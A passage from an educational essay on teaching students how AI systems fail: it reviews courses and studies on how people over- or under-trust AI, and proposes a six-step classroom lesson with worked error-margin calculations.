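This method can raise a false alarm. If a hospital changes how it writes dates, a classifier could separate old records from new ones perfectly even though the change has no effect on diagnosis. Students should therefore treat a detected shift as a reason to measure accuracy again, not as proof that accuracy has fallen. The method also misses pure concept shift.

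The method also requires training data, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have, but they can still experiment with the chatbot's inputs. *Breaking Things Systematically* (Ballsun-Stanton, 2025) has students trigger failures deliberately, look for the causes, learn to predict when a model will fail and compile a "don't trust" catalogue. Prediction is a particularly good exercise because students can always find some explanation for a failure after they have seen it.

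However, the session's stated aims are all about failures. A student who records only failures can't tell whether ten of them came from 12 attempts or 1,000. A catalogue without model names and dates would also become outdated quickly, and nobody could tell which entries to remove.

Oregon State University's *AI Limitations*, a lesson in an introductory course, focuses on hallucinations, which it defines loosely enough to include any incorrect answer that a generative AI system presents as correct. One example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a legal filing cited nonexistent cases. Under this definition, inventing a court case and miscounting fingers are the same kind of failure. However, a lawyer can check a citation by looking it up, while detecting a counting error may require a test with many pictures.

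The lesson reminds students that people make mistakes too, a useful comparison that many accounts of AI failures leave out. It adds that many AI systems currently hallucinate more than a relevant human would. That claim should specify the model, task and date, because "currently" will refer to a different time when next year's students read it.

### The University of Cape Town course

*Generative AI for Research*, a 12-week postgraduate course at the University of Cape Town, deals with this problem directly. Jonathan Shock, a mathematician and physicist who leads the research group Shocklab, runs the course. He explains in *About the Convenor* that students need no background in machine learning or programming. The course covers where AI tools help as well as where they mislead.

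The course teaches students to ask whether anyone has retested a reported failure on newer models. It sorts failures into three groups: largely solved, reduced but persistent, and structural. This is better than a single list of things AI can't do, because it makes students check when a failure was reported and look for later results.

Results from other studies show how the sorting could work in late 2026.

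| Failure | Earlier result | Later result | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled by irrelevant statements in word problems | GPT-4o lost 32 points (2024) | GPT-4o lost at most 2 points on clearer questions (2026) | Largely solved, or partly a flaw in the test |
| Unable to learn games without instructions | Best score 0.5% (March 2026) | 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with saved reasoning | Largely solved for small, closed games |
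| Wrong answers to short, easy questions | At least one earlier model failed each question | GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of its answers wrong | Reduced but persistent |

The first row doesn't fit the scheme very well because only the questions changed, not the model. So students should ask whether a retest changed the model, the questions or both.

The second row's grouping depends on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which would probably put the failure in the middle group. The sorting is reliable only for a particular model in a particular setup.

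### What counts as structural

"Structural" is the hardest label to justify because it is a claim about future systems as well as present ones. The evidence for it can be a proof, a known cause or a long record of failed fixes, and these are not equally strong.

A proof is the strongest evidence that a limit is structural, so the impossibility of preparing for every possible shift counts as structural. But this limit applies to people too. Someone who has learned which animals are called cats would get every answer wrong if the labels were secretly swapped. The proof is a good reason to distrust any guarantee that covers all possible shifts, but it doesn't show that a model will fail after any particular shift.

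Knowing what causes a limit is weaker evidence that the limit is structural, because developers may remove the cause. The reversal curse seemed to follow from the way models learn to predict the next word, yet training on reversed text reduced it. Anyone who calls the curse structural is predicting that developers won't use such methods, or that the methods won't work well enough.

Three different defences failed to stop new attackers from beating the Go program KataGo. This is good evidence that vulnerability to a determined attacker is persistent, but it does not prove that the weakness is permanent.

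A low score alone is the weakest evidence that a failure is structural. A course written in March 2026 could easily have presented the first ARC-AGI-3 scores as a permanent limit of language models, and it would have been wrong within the year.

Even a good classification therefore needs regular revision. Shock publishes the course's source files on GitHub, where readers can report errors, including statistics that no longer match their source. Shock also discloses that AI tools, mainly Claude, helped create much of the content, and that a person has reviewed every page. That review is especially important for claims about AI's limits, because a model writing from its training data may describe systems older than the ones students use.

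## What a good introductory lesson could contain

A lesson on brittleness should make students better at judging when to rely on an AI system. Most students have already seen one succeed or fail at something and drawn conclusions from it. Experiments have found regular patterns in how people draw these conclusions, and a teacher can plan the lesson with those patterns in mind.

### How people generalize from one answer

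Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these responses, on questions from 79 kinds of task.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. A program trained on the responses estimated a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

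Vafa and colleagues then scored how well people's expectations, as predicted by this program, matched the performance of eight models. If someone thinks a model has probability b of being right, the score is b when the model is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong. A large α is for situations where mistakes do a lot of harm. With α = 1, it makes sense to use the model when b is above 50%, and with α = 99 only when b is above 99%.

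GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%, which suggests that people became overconfident about the strongest model. But the scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so their order may well be due to chance.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, measured how many adults failed each of 414 school mathematics problems, then gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT. It solved 82% of them, and its success rate was about the same on problems that people find easy as on those they find hard. But the 911 participants who predicted its results gave it, on average, about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest.

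Participants also lowered their estimates more after an error on an easy problem and raised them more after a success on a hard one. A success on a problem that 87% of adults fail raised the estimate about 13 points more than a success on one that 7% fail. For errors, the effect of difficulty was smaller, about 5 points. Dreyfuss and Raux use the term *human projection* for this habit of assuming that whatever is hard for a person is also hard for AI. A current model would probably solve nearly all of these problems, but people could easily still have the habit.

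A newer experiment casts some doubt on how general the earlier finding is. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. But it was $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

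Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. Their participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easy to spot. If this explanation is right, a teacher should show students a whole range of tasks in order instead of a few surprising failures.

People also carry expectations from one kind of task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. When someone's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher.

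Biswas and colleagues consider any carry-over irrational, which seems too strict for real models, because their scores in different subjects are correlated. The more worrying finding is that people learned slowly within each task, changing their estimates only about half as much as they should under probability theory. For example, if someone starts with an estimate of 70% that carries as much weight as ten observations, one error should lower it to 7/11, or about 64%, but a typical participant would lower it only to about 67%.

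People who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire started with higher expectations of the assistant. A teacher therefore can't assume that learning about AI makes people cautious, although this result doesn't show that it makes them too trusting.

### Why people trust AI both too much and too little

Human projection can lead people to trust a model too much or too little. Someone who watches Bhatia's model solve heavily scrambled puzzles will expect it to solve one that needs a single move, while someone who first sees it fail on that easy puzzle may decide that it can't play at all.

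Dreyfuss and Raux tested how this affects decisions about when to use AI. Participants repeatedly chose whether a person or an AI should solve a math problem, and saw whether their choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. After 60 rounds, participants made a final choice for ten easy and ten hard problems. The best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, for an expected 14.4 correct answers. Using the AI for everything would give 13.2, and using people for everything would give 10.1.

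When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants chose it for everything and 55% found the best policy. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", 15% chose it for everything and 73% found the best policy. Each group had fewer than 60 people, and several features changed together, so it is unclear which one mattered. Still, a teacher loses nothing by calling the system a program and avoiding talk of what it "thinks".

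In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux found that odd mistakes can drive people away from a useful system. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Some participants saw answers that a person might have given after misreading the question, while others saw stranger ones. Afterwards, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles.

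Students can also be too sceptical. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students who used ChatGPT for quiz problems, found that students ignored correct advice and then answered wrongly in 14.6% of attempts. This was more common than following incorrect advice. A lesson made up only of AI failures could make this worse.

### What classroom studies have measured

Teachers can find lessons in which students train a classifier and watch it fail. Many of these lessons use Teachable Machine, a free Google tool that runs in a web browser. In a lesson from Canada Learning Code, a classifier works well on cats but poorly on dogs, because the dogs in its training pictures were fluffy and not very varied. Students then choose better pictures and try again. Everyday AI's *1.1 Introduction to Supervised Machine Learning Lesson*, which takes three 45-minute periods, adds that a larger training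 set may not help if it lacks variety.

In a Czech lesson from AI dětem, a model sorts aliens into families and puts one in the wrong family because it relies heavily on their ears. Students can test that explanation by giving the model other aliens with and without ears.

These lesson plans are sensible, but they don't show that students learn to predict failures. Much of the research on Teachable Machine describes how children use it. *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children* (2021), for instance, aimed to identify the main ways children behave when they train a classifier. *Exploring AI Problem Formulation with Children via Teachable Machines* (2024) found that children often assumed their machine already had abilities nobody had trained. That assumption would be wrong for a classifier trained from scratch, though it is a reasonable guess about a general-purpose model.

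Researchers in Finland measured learning more directly. They ran hands-on workshops on bias in image generators with 209 students in grades four and seven, and gave them a written test before and after. The students' explanations of bias referred to training data significantly more after the workshops. This is encouraging, but explaining a known bias is easier than predicting an unknown failure, and some of the improvement may have come from having already taken the test.

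*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a language model in a science task. This evidence is more useful because it includes what students did, not just what they said. But it covers only the short term, and the workshop taught students to manage their use of a model, not to train a classifier.

The evidence that a short lesson can change behaviour is modest. There seems to be no good evidence yet that watching a skewed classifier fail helps students judge a different AI system.

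### A lesson in six steps

The following lesson suits students old enough to use a chatbot and calculate percentages. Younger children could do the same with a classifier and new pictures.

1. **Choose the questions.** The teacher prepares 20 questions with answers that are easy to check, arranged from easy to hard. Each has five variants, and each variant changes one thing: the names, the numbers, the order of the sentences, the wording, or an added detail that clearly doesn't matter.
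2. **Predict.** Half the class answers some of the original questions without AI, and the other half answers variants of them. Every student then writes down the chance that the model will get each question right, and which change will do the most harm.
3. **Test the originals.** Students enter each question in a new conversation, with the same settings every time. They ask it five times, to see how much the answers vary when nothing changes.
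4. **Change one thing.** Students enter the variants in the same way. If one kind of change seems especially harmful, they try it on new questions, because the worst of five results will often look bad by chance.
5. **Retest.** They repeat the test on the newest model available, with identical questions and settings.
6. **Record.** They write down the full name of each model, the date, the settings, the prompts, and the number of successes as well as failures. They then compare the results with their predictions.

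Asking each model the 20 originals five times each and the 100 variants once each takes 200 prompts per model, or eight for each student in a class of 25. The students' own answers help show whether the variants are harder for people. After the retest, the class can try sorting the failures into Shock's three groups.

The class might find hardly any errors. GPT-6.2 Astra would make only about two mistakes on 100 variants, if its results in Kelly and colleagues' test of short questions are a guide. The teacher should present finding few errors as a valid result. Even if the model answers all 20 original questions correctly, its true error rate on such questions could be as high as about 14%.

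### The calculation, with invented numbers

Suppose a model answers 18 of the 20 original questions correctly on the first attempt. The table groups the questions by how many of their five variants the model also gets right. All the figures are invented.

| Variants right | Questions | Originals right | Correct variant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 11 | 55 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
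| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 81 |

The model answers 18 of the 20 original questions correctly (90%) and 81 of the 100 variants (81%). It gets all five variants right for 11 of the 20 questions, or 55%. If it had the same 81% chance on every variant, that share would be only about 0.81⁵ = 35%. Its mistakes are therefore concentrated on certain questions, and students can look for what those questions have in common.

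For a share p of n questions, a rough 95% margin of error is

2 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

This gives a margin of error of 13 points for the original accuracy and 22 points for the share with all variants right. The formula is crude with so few questions, especially near 0% or 100%. For the original accuracy, it gives a range that extends to an impossible 103%, while a better method gives about 70% to 97%.

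To find the margin for the variants, students should calculate the share of variants right for each question, find the standard deviation of those 20 shares (0.27), divide it by √20 and double the result, which gives about 12 points. Using n = 100 would give a margin of 8 points, which is too small because the five versions of each question are not independent.

The drop from 90% to 81% needs its own margin of error. For each question, students score the original answer 1 if it was right or 0 if it was wrong, then subtract the share of variants answered correctly. These 20 differences average 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.20, so the drop is 9 points with a margin of error of about 9 points. The true drop could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 18 points. Four classes using different questions could roughly halve the margin by pooling their results.

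Repeating the original questions shows how often the model fails without any changes. Suppose it gets all five attempts right for 15 of the 20 questions when nothing changes, but for only 11 when the variants differ. It would be wrong to blame the changes for all nine questions with a failed variant, since five questions had a failed attempt even without changes.

### Three teaching examples

A teacher can also show students a failure that researchers have already studied. The table compares three.

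| Example | What it makes visible | What it may wrongly suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding-puzzle model | A very high average can hide failure on a rare kind of case | AI models generally fail on the easiest cases, or rare training data explains every failure |
| Shortcut classifier | Training examples affect which feature a model uses | Every failure is a form of unfairness, or users can fix any model by changing its data |
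| ARC-AGI-3 | A reported limit can become outdated within months | Every weakness will soon disappear, or a top score proves general intelligence |

The sliding puzzle is the best of the three for explaining why a test can miss a failure. Students can try the puzzle and generate random boards on Bhatia's web page. Someone who generated a new board every second would wait about eight thousand years to see one of the easiest boards. But a chatbot may handle the same board quite differently, so the teacher should have students test a chatbot.

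If there is time for only one example, a shortcut classifier is the best choice because students can find the cause and remove it within the lesson. They should also see a case where more pictures of the same kind do not help. A teacher can start with shortcuts based on ears or backgrounds, before discussing cases that involve people, so that students do not think shortcuts are always about unfairness.

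The best reason to date every claim is that ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from below 1% in March 2026 to nearly 100% later that year. The teacher should mention that the highest score depended on the harness. Students also need a counterexample, such as the Go program that new attackers could still beat after three attempts to defend it, or they might conclude that developers will eventually fix every weakness.

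### Tested and untested advice

Studies support only some of this advice. The evidence that people predict AI performance badly is fairly strong, though much of it comes from studies with paid online participants and older models. Presenting the AI neutrally improved decisions in one small experiment, and one two-hour workshop briefly changed students' behaviour.

The lesson could also look at students' confidence in themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* reports that people who overestimated their own performance tended to use AI too little, and that a tutorial helped them judge themselves and rely on AI more appropriately. But the tutorial could make people who had underestimated themselves rely on AI less appropriately. The same lesson may therefore help some students and harm others, which a class average would hide.

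The six-step lesson is untested as a whole. It seems reasonable to expect written predictions to make students notice their mistakes, repeated prompts to teach them about chance, and dated records to discourage outdated claims. The choice of examples is also a matter of judgement.

Researchers could test the lesson by randomly assigning some classes to it and others to an ordinary lesson on AI. A few weeks later, students would get an unfamiliar model and choose, for each question, whether to use its answer or their own. The researchers should count both the wrong answers students accept and the right answers they reject, because a lesson that only made students more suspicious would lead them to reject more of both.
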